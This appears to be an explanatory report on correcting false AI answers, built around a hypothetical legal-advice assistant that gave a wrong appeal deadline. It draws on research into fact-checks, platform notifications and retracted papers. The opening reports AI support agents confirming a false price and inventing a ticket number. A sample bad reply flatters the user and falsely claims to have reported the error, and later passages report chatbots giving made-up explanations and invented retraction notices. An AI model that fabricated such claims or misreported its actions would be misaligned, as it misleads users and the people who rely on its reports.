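Two cases from 2026 show what to avoid. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that 24 rolls would now cost $69.50, when that was the price of 48. When the customer questioned this, the company's AI agent apologised for "unclear messaging" but confirmed the false price. At Meta, a support chatbot told a man that it was passing his case to a human and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had made the ticket up, it admitted that the number was fake and no ticket existed.

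A good withdrawal has four parts. It names the false claim, gives the replacement and its source, says which earlier advice depended on the claim, and promises only what the system can do. Suppose the tenant's decision came on 1 March, and the assistant has also told her to wait for her landlord's records before filing. Here is a bad reply to her message about the neighbour:

> You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry for the confusion! Appeal deadlines can be tricky. While 30 days is a common time limit, some appeals may need to be filed sooner, so it's always worth checking. I've learned from this mistake and reported it to our team so that it won't happen again.

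It agrees with her without telling her the deadline, and she could easily conclude that 30 days still applies. It leaves the advice to wait in place. The last sentence is false, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights and nobody has given this assistant a way to file reports. A better reply is:

> The 30-day deadline given earlier is wrong. You have 15 days to appeal, according to the court's page on tenancy appeals (linked here). Your decision came on 1 March, so your last day is 16 March, not 31 March. The earlier advice to wait for your landlord's records no longer applies. You can file the form without them by 16 March and ask the court whether you can send them afterwards. This assistant can't report the error, but you can send this conversation to the charity's staff by pressing "Report" below.

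The reply states the false figure once so that she knows which statement to discard. It avoids "I" so as not to suggest a person who feels sorry, although a brief "sorry" would do no harm if it came after the deadline. It doesn't explain the error because the assistant doesn't know the cause. Magnus and colleagues report that when a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot why it couldn't link to its sources, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse them. When pressed, it said that it shouldn't have made those claims and gave its training data and instructions as the reason instead.

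If the charity later connects the assistant to its reporting system, the assistant can say it has filed a report, but only after the system has returned a reference number. Ordinary software should check that number, not the model that writes the reply.

The wording has to change when the court's page doesn't confirm what the user says:

| Situation | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The user doubts the 30-day answer, but the court's page won't load | "Don't rely on the 30-day deadline given earlier. The court's page isn't loading, so the correct deadline is unconfirmed and may be shorter. Call the court today." |
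| The assistant has said 15 days, the page confirms it, and the user insists on 30 | "The deadline is 15 days, according to the court's page. The 30-day limit there is for a different kind of appeal. If your decision letter gives another date, ask the court which applies." |

The first retracts a statement without replacing it, which is better than guessing. The second keeps a true answer without flattering the user, and gives her a way to show that her case is different.

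### When the assistant remembers earlier conversations

Some assistants keep notes between conversations. If staff confirm the deadline error on 8 March and the tenant returns on 10 March to ask about repairs, the assistant should tell her about the error, because she can still appeal and has no reason to ask about the deadline again. Persistent honesty would also require this. Correcting a wrong film date can wait until she mentions the film.

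The assistant won't detect the old error by itself, so the deployer has to supply a list of confirmed errors, with the dates and products affected, for software to compare with the saved notes. If a note itself contains a false deadline, such as "appeal due by 31 March", the assistant could repeat it in every later conversation, even after the model is fixed. Staff should correct such notes before the assistant uses them again.

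If a saved note records only that a tenant asked about an appeal, and not what the assistant told her, the assistant shouldn't claim to remember giving her the wrong answer. It can write that before 8 March it told some users they had 30 days to appeal, that the correct limit is 15 days, and that she should check her deadline.

Raising a correction unprompted can also expose private information. People share tablets and accounts, and a message about an eviction appeal might appear in front of a partner or an employer. The assistant can first say that it has an important correction to an earlier answer and ask whether to show it. If a user has turned memory off, the company should not keep notes for the sake of later corrections.

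It is also unclear whether self-correction would preserve trust after repeated mistakes. Sen and Lee tested one error in one sitting and leave this question open.

Memory also helps only users who come back in time. If the tenant next opens the assistant on 20 March, her 16 March deadline will already have passed. When an error is urgent, the charity has to contact her itself.

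## Reaching the people who already received the false answer

A retroactive notification is a message to people who have already received a false statement. Suppose the tenants' charity emails everyone its assistant told "30 days". The email helps a tenant only if she sees it, believes it and remembers the right date when she plans her appeal. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from news and social media, where researchers can observe both a falsehood and its correction.

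### Whether the correction arrives

Reach is the share of people exposed to a false statement who also see its correction. It can be very small when the correction is on a separate website. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) tracked the web visits of 2,525 Americans in the weeks around that election. Of these, 111 read at least one article that a fact-checker had rated as false, and three of them (2.7%) also read the fact-check. With so few people, the true share could be between about 0.6% and 8%.

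About 42% of the people who visited an untrustworthy site also visited one of four fact-checking sites during the study, but they mostly read about other claims. Clinton and Trump supporters went to Google within 30 seconds of only 2% of their visits to untrustworthy sites. The tracking would have missed corrections people heard on television or from friends. Even so, the charity can't expect a tenant who trusts the 30-day answer to look for a corrections page.

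Often there is no correction to find. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers addressed 63 of them (47%). For those 63, the median delay between the rumour and the first fact-check was four days, by which time 79% of the posts about the rumour had already been made. The median understates the overall delay because it excludes the rumours that were never checked. Posts that linked to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the conversation about the checked rumours.

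Fact-checkers also favoured claims that were easy to refute. They covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about voters being kept from voting. A company that corrects the errors that are easiest to prove could similarly neglect the most harmful ones.

Corrections work better when they are attached to the false statement itself. On X, volunteers write short Community Notes about misleading posts, and X displays a note once people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. In the final figures, from the University of Giessen's version of the paper, a note cut later reposts by 61.2% on average. In the 2024 version, the reduction was 68.0%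 for notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post and 46.1% for those that took 20 to 24 hours.

But such a post gets half of its first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a post has typically reached about 80% of its audience before a note appears. If the same is true of reposts, a note that cuts later reposts by 61.2% prevents only about 12% of all reposts. Most proposed notes never appear. X displayed 10.1% of the notes that Chuai and colleagues studied.

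Volunteers can't attach notes to private conversations, but the charity may have a list of the people who received the falsehood, which fact-checkers lack. The low reach of fact-checks suggests that few people will see a correction they have to find themselves, but it is a poor guide to the reach of messages that a company sends directly.

### Why published delays differ

Estimates of how long Community Notes take range from a few hours to almost three days, partly because researchers use different start and end points. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) alone reports three different figures. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers health posts, splits the wait into two stages.

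| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | A volunteer writes the note | Raters find it helpful | Median 6.2 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | The post appears | X displays the note | Median 15.3 hours, mean 65.7 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | The post appears | X displays the note | Median 18.1 hours, mean 61.4 hours |
| *Beyond the Crowd* | The post appears | A volunteer writes the first note | Median 10.4 hours |
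| *Beyond the Crowd* | Voting on the note begins | Raters reach a verdict, helpful or not | Median 7.2 hours |
| Wack and colleagues | The rumour appears | The first fact-check appears | Median four days |

The means are far higher than the medians because a few notes arrive days or weeks late. The studies also cover different periods and kinds of post, and their figures for delay to display exclude notes that X never displayed.

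An AI company could exploit the same ambiguity. If the wrong deadline circulates for 86 days before a volunteer reports it, and the charity emails its users on day 90, it can truthfully claim to have responded in four days. The charity should record the dates of the first known false answer, the first report, the repair and the email to users, so that anyone can calculate the full delay.

### Whether people believe it

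The continued influence effect occurs when false information still shapes people's reasoning after they have seen it corrected. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that this happens frequently, even with well-designed corrections. A tenant may accept that the deadline isn't 30 days and still wait for her landlord's records, as she planned to when she thought it was. According to the review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), false beliefs are less likely to persist if a correction supplies an alternative account instead of just a retraction. The charity's email should therefore give the true deadline and tell her which plans to drop.

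Companies have sometimes feared that repeating a falsehood to correct it would strengthen people's belief in it. The idea of this "backfire effect" goes back to a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler, in which students who read corrections of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction came to believe the claim more firmly. *Correcting the Record* (2020), a paper by the campaign group Avaaz, describes a later attempt by the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood to provoke the effect. They tried 52 scenarios on 10,000 people and never saw it. In *Facebook's Responsibility* (2020), Porter calls backfire "at best, vanishingly rare". Avaaz has funded the pair's work and wants platforms to send more corrections, but Nyhan and Reifler also worked with the pair on a 2019 paper that Avaaz cites as evidence against the effect.

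So the email can safely mention the 30 days. People seem to differ here from the language models that learned false claims from documents labelled as false. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier research even suggests it is best to restate a myth when retracting it.

Two experiments with 2,683 people tested when a correction should arrive. Participants saw 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag before each headline, some saw it alongside, and some saw it just after reading and rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again. Tags shown after reading reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside. Tags shown beforehand increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

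This is encouraging for retroactive notification, which always comes after people have formed a belief. But the tags in the experiment came moments after each headline, while the charity's email may come weeks after the answer. Brashier and colleagues did not test a longer gap, but they suggest it could help, since people sometimes learn better from delayed feedback than from immediate feedback.

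### How long the change lasts

Experiments during the pandemic suggest that corrected beliefs can return quickly. People in the United States, Great Britain and Canada read fact-checks of four false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that antibiotics can treat it. Immediately afterwards, they rated the claims less accurate than other participants did, by about 30% in the American sample, 45% in the British one and 16–19% in the two Canadian ones. By the next survey, roughly five weeks later in the United States and eight in Britain, the difference was no longer measurable. Reading the fact-checks a second time lowered belief again, but no more than the first reading did.

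*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging results. In eight experiments during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign, the effects of fact-checks faded but did not vanish. The evidence therefore shows that the effects of corrections fade, but findings differ on how fast.

The effect of a single correction may wear off, but this matters less when the false answer was about a deadline. A tenant needs to remember the right date only until she files her appeal, which is 15 days at most. The email should help her act immediately by giving the last day to enter in her calendar and explaining where to find the form. A wrong dose for a daily medicine is harder to correct because the patient relies on the belief every day for months, so the company should also send a reminder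 and ask the patient to write the correct dose on the packet.

One fact-check in the pandemic experiments also had a side effect. It rejected the story that China had created the virus as a weapon, but people who read it became less inclined to believe that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The fact-check had not mentioned that theory, and later reports made it more plausible. A correction about one appeal could similarly mislead a tenant whose different appeal really does have a 30-day limit, so the email must make clear which deadline it is correcting.

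Corrections also don't seem to make people more careful in general. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in what people posted after receiving a note. A tenant who learns that the assistant got one deadline wrong may well trust its next answer just as much, so the charity will have to send a new message for each serious error.

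### Facebook's messages about COVID-19

Facebook tried notifying users retroactively in 2020. Until then, it typically didn't tell people when they had engaged with something that fact-checkers later debunked, according to Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020). The exception was a page, added after the 2016 election, where users could check whether they had liked an account run by Russian trolls. They had to find the page themselves, and it didn't cover posts they had seen or shared.

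In April 2020, Facebook's vice-president Guy Rosen announced that the company would message people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it had since removed. The messages would direct them to myths debunked by the World Health Organization (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). The messages did not identify the false post. Their headline was "Help friends and family avoid false information about COVID-19", according to Newton in *Coronavirus misinformation is putting Facebook to the test*.

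Avaaz wanted Facebook to tell every person who had viewed a false post exactly what was wrong with it. Rosen replied that a special message could make a hoax more visible than it had been originally, for instance to people who had scrolled past without taking it in. Newton saw the opposite problem with the WHO's page, which listed 19 myths, because few people would scroll down to the one they had shared.

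Rosen's objection has some merit for social networks, where people see hundreds of posts they didn't ask for. It is much weaker for chatbots. The tenant asked about her deadline and read the reply, so an email correcting the deadline from 30 days to 15 is unlikely to introduce her to a falsehood she had missed.

The two sides also disagreed about who should get the messages. Avaaz had examined 100 false posts about the virus and estimated that people had shared them 1.7 million times and viewed them 117 million times, almost 70 views for every share. VentureBeat reported that anyone who had the content in their feed would get an alert, but Rosen announced messages only for people who had liked, reacted to or commented on it. If he described the programme correctly, Facebook left out most of the people who had seen the posts.

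In December 2020, Facebook made the messages explicit by telling people that it had removed a post they had interacted with. When they clicked the notification, they saw a thumbnail of the post, how they had engaged with it and why it was false. Rosen attributed the redesign to research on what people found helpful. TechNadu's *Facebook to Fight Coronavirus Misinformation With Direct Notifications* adds that many had not understood why the earlier message appeared in their feed. The redesign brought Facebook most of the way to Avaaz's position on wording, but not on who should be told.

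Two months later, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. In May 2021, it stopped removing the claim because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. If Facebook sent any notifications about the claim in between, it told people that an unsettled question was settled. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and notes on health and politics were more likely to do so. A company should keep a list of everyone it sends a correction to, so it can write to them again if the correction turns out to be wrong.

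### What platforms have done since

By May 2021, Facebook was notifying people who had shared a post that a fact-checker later rated. Its *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) describes a redesign of these notifications that included the fact-checker's article. Since 2023, X has notified people who engaged with a post that later received a Community Note, according to Social Media Today. heise online's *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications* reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was testing the same kind of notification in 2025.

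X notifies these people only after a note has been visible for 24 hours. X's owner, Elon Musk, announced in July 2026 that they would also get a direct message. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) suggests that a message may be harder to ignore than a notification.

There is little evidence on how well such messages work. According to *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), no intervention that corrects misinformation after people have seen it was known to have been tested on a real platform. The closest test is an experiment that Avaaz commissioned from Porter and Wood, later published in the Journal of Politics. They showed 2,000 Americans a copy of Facebook's news feed containing up to five false posts, then a second feed with corrections of some of them. On average, belief in the false posts was 49.4% lower among people who saw the correction than among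 those who saw only the falsehood. George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* notes that the simulation left out the influence of friends. A larger limitation for the charity is that everyone in the correction group received the correction minutes after the falsehood, without having to open an email.

It is harder to tell whether any AI provider has sent such a message about a false answer. None of the companies mentioned contacting past users in their published replies to NPR and Full Fact. A provider could have written to users on another occasion without leaving a public trace, because the message would appear only in their private accounts.

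### What an email about the deadline could achieve

The appeals assistant gave 30,000 false answers in three months. To estimate how many people an email could help, assume that:

- the false answers were spread evenly over 90 days, one per person;
- each person's 15-day limit began on the day of the answer;
- the charity can contact 80% of them;
- 40% of those it contacts open the message at once.

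The assistant misinformed about 333 people a day, so 5,000 people are still within their 15 days to appeal. Of the 30,000, 80% get the email and 40% of those open it, so 9,600 people read it. Only 1,600 of them can still appeal in time. The second column shows what would have happened if the charity had caught the error after 15 days.

| | Found after 90 days | Found after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
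| People given the false deadline | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Still within their 15 days | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Contactable | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| Read the message at once | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| Read it in time to appeal | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Once the error has lasted 15 days, the number in the last row stays at about 1,600 (333 people a day × 15 days × 0.8 × 0.4), however much longer the error runs. Finding the error earlier prevents 25,000 false answers, though it doesn't make the email more effective. If the charity doubled the opening rate to 80%, another 1,600 people would read the correction in time. Finding the error five days sooner would spare slightly more people, about 1,667, from receiving the false answer at all.

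The real number could be higher or lower. If another 30% of those contacted open the email five days later, 800 more people will read it in time. If tenants typically ask five days after their decision arrives, they have only ten days left to appeal, and the number of immediate readers who can still do so drops from 1,600 to about 1,070. Some of the 1,600 would have filed early anyway, and others never meant to appeal. A 24-hour wait like X's would mean about 107 fewer people read the email in time. X has a reason to wait because its notes often disappear, but the charity has already confirmed the deadline against the court's own rule.

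The message should still go to the 8,000 people who will read it too late. It lets them ask the court for more time and gives them written evidence of why they missed the deadline.

### Finding the recipients without keeping everything

The charity can write only to people it can identify. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, it still has all 5,000 false answers from the last 15 days. If it deletes them after seven days, it has only about 2,300 of those answers. A useful retention period therefore lasts at least as long as a correction can still prevent harm, which varies by subject.

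Longer retention has a price. A store of conversations about evictions is valuable to hackers, landlords and lawyers, and most of the people in it will never need a correction. There are ways to keep less:

- The charity can delete the text early and keep only the account, the date and a topic code, such as "appeal deadline". The code still reveals something private, but much less than the conversation does.
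- The assistant can show a button under answers about deadlines and doses that reads "Tell me if this answer changes", and store an address only for people who press it. Few people may bother, and those most confident in a false answer have the least reason to.
- An app can keep the conversations on the user's own phone, download a list of confirmed errors and check for matches there. The charity then never learns who received a correction, so it can't measure reach.

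Even with full logs, a search for false answers will miss some because their wording varies. For an urgent error, it is safer to write to everyone who recently asked about the deadline. At 40,000 questions a month, covering the last 15 days means sending 20,000 messages, 15,000 of them to people who already have the right answer. The messages must then say "our assistant may have told you" instead of "our assistant told you". Software can do most of this search, and the charity should let staff read only the sample of logs they need to check the results.

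### Messages that reveal too much

An email can expose private information to people who share the user's device or inbox, as can a correction inside the assistant. For questions about HIV, pregnancy or a violent partner, a careless message could do more harm than the false answer. The safest email says only that there is a correction and asks the user to sign in, but fewer people will then read the correction. If a fifth of those who open the email never sign in, only 1,280 of the 1,600 timely readers will see it.

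For the appeal deadline, a reasonable compromise is to include the date and leave out the subject:

> Subject: Correction to an answer from 3 March
>
> On 3 March our assistant told you that the deadline you asked about was 30 days. That was wrong. The deadline is 15 days from the date of your decision. If your decision is dated 3 March, your last day is 18 March, so please don't wait for other documents. To check this and find the form, sign in to your account on our website. If the date has passed, call us today, because you may be able to ask for more time.

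The message identifies the appeal by the date of the question, so it doesn't have to mention a tenancy. The sender's name could still reveal the subject, so for more dangerous topics the charity should use only the sign-in version. Users could also choose in advance how to receive corrections.

The email contains no link because an unexpected message about a legal deadline looks like a scam. When Avaaz tested designs for its corrections, over half of the testers doubted that the corrections were genuine because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any. The charity should explain on its sign-up page that it sends corrections, and show the emailed message inside the assistant too, so that users can confirm the email is genuine.

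### Too many messages

If frequent emails about trivial errors cut the opening rate from 40% to 20%, the next email about a deadline will reach 800 people in time instead of 1,600. The charity should therefore email users only about urgent errors and leave routine corrections to the assistant.

Avaaz proposed requiring platforms to send corrections once a significant number of people, such as 10,000, had viewed a falsehood. A threshold like that would cover the wrong film date but not the fraud accusation that reached 20 people.

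### Users whom only a deployer can reach

When the fault is in the model, the provider's correction has to pass through each deployer, because the provider usually doesn't have their users' addresses. Suppose the 30,000 false answers came from many small organisations using the same model, and organisations serving 60% of the recipients forward the provider's warning immediately. The number of people who read it in time falls from 1,600 to 960. If they all take three days to forward it, the number falls to 768.

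The provider can shorten the delay by sending deployers an email that is ready to send, a search query that finds the affected conversations, and the date after which the message is no longer useful. It can also ask each deployer to confirm how many people it contacted. These terms belong in the contract, because a deployer that first learns of them in an emergency may worry more about embarrassment than about its users. Some deployers have no user accounts or email addresses, so they can only put a banner above the assistant for the next few weeks, which reaches only people who return.

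Some people heard the false deadline second-hand. If a tenant told her neighbour "you have 30 days", the charity has a record of the tenant but not of the neighbour. Facebook's 2021 notification included a prompt to share the fact-check, and the charity's email could likewise ask readers to pass the correction on to anyone they had told about the deadline.

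## What retracted research shows about stopping further copies

The charity can email the tenants its assistant misinformed, but people will already have copied some of the false answers elsewhere, and fixing the assistant won't correct those copies. For example, an advice centre might paste "you have 30 days to appeal" into a leaflet, a community website might reprint the leaflet, and another company's assistant might retrieve the claim from that website.

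Researchers have studied the same problem in detail in scientific publishing. By the time a journal retracts a paper, other papers, medical guidelines and encyclopedia articles may already rely on it. The comparison is imperfect because a retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false. Gracia examined 12,651 retractions of papers whose titles matched entries in an AI training dataset. The stated reasons included errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarised finding can be true, unlike any repetition of the "30 days" claim about this appeal.

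### From the journal to the encyclopedia

A journal that retracts a paper publishes a notice and should also mark the paper itself. Most papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets software recognise the same paper on any website. Indexes such as PubMed and OpenAlex collect publishers' records so that researchers can search them. Researchers save records from an index to a reference manager, a program that stores references and inserts them into new papers. Systematic reviewers gather the trials on a medical question, and committees use their reviews to write guidelines for doctors. Wikipedia's editors cite papers of every kind.

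The warning can disappear at any of these stages. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from a US standards body, says that some publishers give the retraction notice and the paper the same DOI, or delete the paper's record instead of updating it. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) points out that indexes also mark retractions inconsistently.

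In a comment under Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, a reader describes downloading the records of 47 retracted papers from the index Web of Science in one batch. Only the "article type" field identified the papers as retracted, and the reference manager EndNote showed no alert. Records downloaded one at a time were clearly marked as retracted.

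Anyone who saved a PDF before the retraction has a copy with no retraction mark. Authors who have already cited the paper learn of the retraction only if they see the notice, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *RetractoBot*. Retracted research also appears in policy documents and on social media, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), and journals have no control over either.

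### Citations after a retraction

To see how often papers are still used after retraction, Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, and the average was 5.6, raised by a single paper that received 637 of the 2,210 citations.

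Few citations made after a paper is retracted tell the reader about the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a study of biomedical articles in which only 5.4% of the passages citing retracted papers mentioned the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, gives a general figure of about 5%.

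It is less clear how much a retraction reduces citations. In a 2026 preprint that Retraction Watch describes, Hugo Studd and three colleagues followed 172 papers on clinical trials by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of them, published expressions of concern (warnings of possible problems) about 38, and attached other notices to 41. The other 70 had no notice. Citations of papers with and without notices peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined similarly. The researchers found little evidence that any kind of notice made a meaningful difference.

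Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that the result applies generally, since all the papers are by one author. Studd and his colleagues reply that the papers appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. One journal's poor notices therefore don't explain the result, but papers in other fields may still fare differently. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* cites some contrary evidence from a 2025 study, in which highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction.

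The delay may matter more than the type of notice. The notices on Asemi's papers came an average of five years after publication, when citations were already near their peak. Studd and his colleagues suggest that the trials were probably embedded in the literature by then. Their study therefore tested late notices. A charity that confirms an error within days can act before most of the copying happens, and it should look for copies the same week it writes to its users.

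### How a retracted trial reaches a guideline

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate, so a single bad trial can distort a conclusion that seems to rest on many. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced the citations of 1,330 retracted trials and found that 312 had entered meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. They recalculated the 3,902 meta-analyses they could reproduce exactly, leaving out the retracted trials.

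| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The result changed direction, for example from favouring a drug to favouring its rival | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both of these changed | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

In about four out of five meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed. Changes were more common in meta-analyses with few trials, because each trial has more weight.

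One review compared drugs for nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials included, patients who took droperidol were 1.36 times as likely to feel sick as those who took granisetron. Without the retracted trials, only three remained, and the ratio fell to 0.94, with too much uncertainty to show which drug was better. Journals had retracted all eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, so no evidence was left on that question. A 2014 guideline that drew on this review called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established".

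Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews with badly distorted conclusions. These guidelines did not necessarily give wrong advice. The nausea guideline, for example, did not use the distorted comparison between droperidol and granisetron. Xu and colleagues also say that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 retracted trials, a quarter of the total, that were included in a meta-analysis.

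Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38.3%) came out after at least one trial they included had been retracted. Checking each trial again just before publication could have revealed many of those retractions and prevented some of this copying. An advice centre can likewise check every deadline in a leaflet against the court's page on the day the leaflet goes to print.

### Emailing people who have already made a copy

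The obvious remedy is to tell people that they have cited a retracted paper. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, tested this in a randomised trial of RetractoBot, a program that finds these people and emails them. The trial covered 15,921 retracted articles, split at random into two groups. RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited the 7,958 articles in the first group and sent nothing about the 7,963 in the second.

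RetractoBot delivered 246,749 emails in January and early February 2024. The researchers waited three months, to avoid counting papers that were already in press, and then counted new citations for a year. The emails had no significant effect on the citation rate (difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041).

Of the 15,667 recipients who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions in their email. These respondents may not be typical, since there was only about one response for every 16 emails. Of the 482 people who sent substantive comments, 57.7% were positive about the project.

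RetractoBot's emails told people something new but did not reduce new citations of retracted articles. One likely reason is that the emails went to people who had already cited an article, while the trial counted new citations by anyone. A researcher who had never cited the article received no email and could cite it the following year. DeVito and colleagues suggest that the retraction warnings some reference managers now give their users may also help explain the result. Those warnings would cover both groups of articles in the trial, so the emails would add less.

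The trial is therefore weak evidence against emailing misinformed tenants. The charity's email is meant to change what the recipient does, and a tenant who could lose her appeal has a much stronger reason to act than a researcher with an old reference. But the trial suggests that writing to past users won't stop new people from learning the falsehood elsewhere.

A smaller trial tested whether emails lead people to correct what they have already published. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 reviews and guidelines that used at least one of 27 retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology as evidence. They judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of these publications, 39 of them substantially.

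Researchers sent up to three emails about each of 86 publications, varying at random who received them, and got replies about 44 (51%). Writing to three authors brought more replies than writing to one (62% versus 40%), while copying in the journal's editor made no clear difference. A year later, only nine publications had a correction. Neither the number of people emailed nor the seriousness of the problem affected whether a correction appeared.

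Because the researchers sent emails about all 86 publications, the trial can't show how many corrections would have appeared without the emails. It does show that a reply is a poor sign of a correction. Avenell and colleagues conclude that someone should mark the affected publications until their authors resolve the problem. Likewise, if a website still gives the wrong deadline, the charity should write to several people at the organisation and, without waiting for an answer, exclude the page from its own assistant's documents.

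### Wikipedia and its bot

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so researchers can see exactly when an editor adds or removes a citation. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition and counted 845 (71.6%) as needing repair. Editors had added 608 of these before the retraction and 237 after it, without a warning in the text.

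The 237 are surprising because publishers often print "RETRACTED" across such papers. Shi and colleagues suggest that some editors work from PDFs they saved earlier or copy references from other works without visiting the publisher's page.

In this study, a citation counts as repaired if an editor has removed it or added a warning to the text of the article. The median time to repair was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. When the researchers collected their data in October 2024, 278 of the 845 citations (32.9%) were still unrepaired. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences and 1,846 days in the health sciences, where errors could do more harm. Articles with more editors were not repaired noticeably faster.

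A program called RetractionBot looks for citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia and flags them in the article's reference list. Shi and colleagues don't count the flag itself as a repair, because many readers never look at the references. But among citations not yet repaired, editors repaired flagged ones at 2.34 times the rate of unflagged ones, after adjustment for other differences. The researchers counted each citation as unflagged until the day the bot reached it. Otherwise repairs of flagged citations would have looked slower than they were, since a citation has to stay unrepaired long enough for the bot to find it.

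The association doesn't prove that the flags caused the faster repairs, because nobody assigned them at random. The bot might read references more reliably on well-kept pages, whose editors would have noticed the retraction sooner anyway. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the number of editors and references on each page, but not for how careful the editors were. In a fair test, the bot would flag a random half of the citations it finds, and researchers would compare how quickly editors repaired each half.

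A flag could still plausibly work better than an email because it is attached to the copy, where anyone who edits the page can see it and fix the problem at once. An email reaches one author, who may have changed jobs and must persuade a journal to publish a correction.

### How AI tools handle retracted papers

An AI tool that searches or summarises research can pass on a retracted finding without the retraction notice. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted articles in Retraction Watch's list and the five most recently retracted. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

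ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 retracted articles, the most of any tool. Claude did so for seven, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for six each, Perplexity for five and Microsoft Copilot for four. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, did so for none. When asked about a topic, Copilot presented the retracted article without a warning in two cases, the fewest of any tool, and SciSpace did so in eight, the most. Asking the same question twice changed whether the answer was correct in 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus.

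The strict scoring counted an answer as wrong if it called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction. This is reasonable, since a reader could take the criticism for an ordinary scientific dispute. With only 15 articles, the ranking of the better tools could easily be due to chance. The tested models, which included Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5, are also old by now, so the results are weak evidence of how often their successors fail.

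Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models could identify retracted papers without a web search. He gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. All the retractions dated from before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS recognised 18% of the papers as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models' explanations often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the text, which suggests that the models relied only on the text provided and recalled nothing about the paper.

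When Thelwall gave the models the full text of papers that were still valid, they wrongly described the papers as retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. Some of those answers included a detailed and entirely invented retraction notice. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. These results apply to models working offline, but an assistant that searches the web can look up a paper's status if it is built to do so.

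In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three models from 2024 and early 2025 which study had reached each paper's conclusion.

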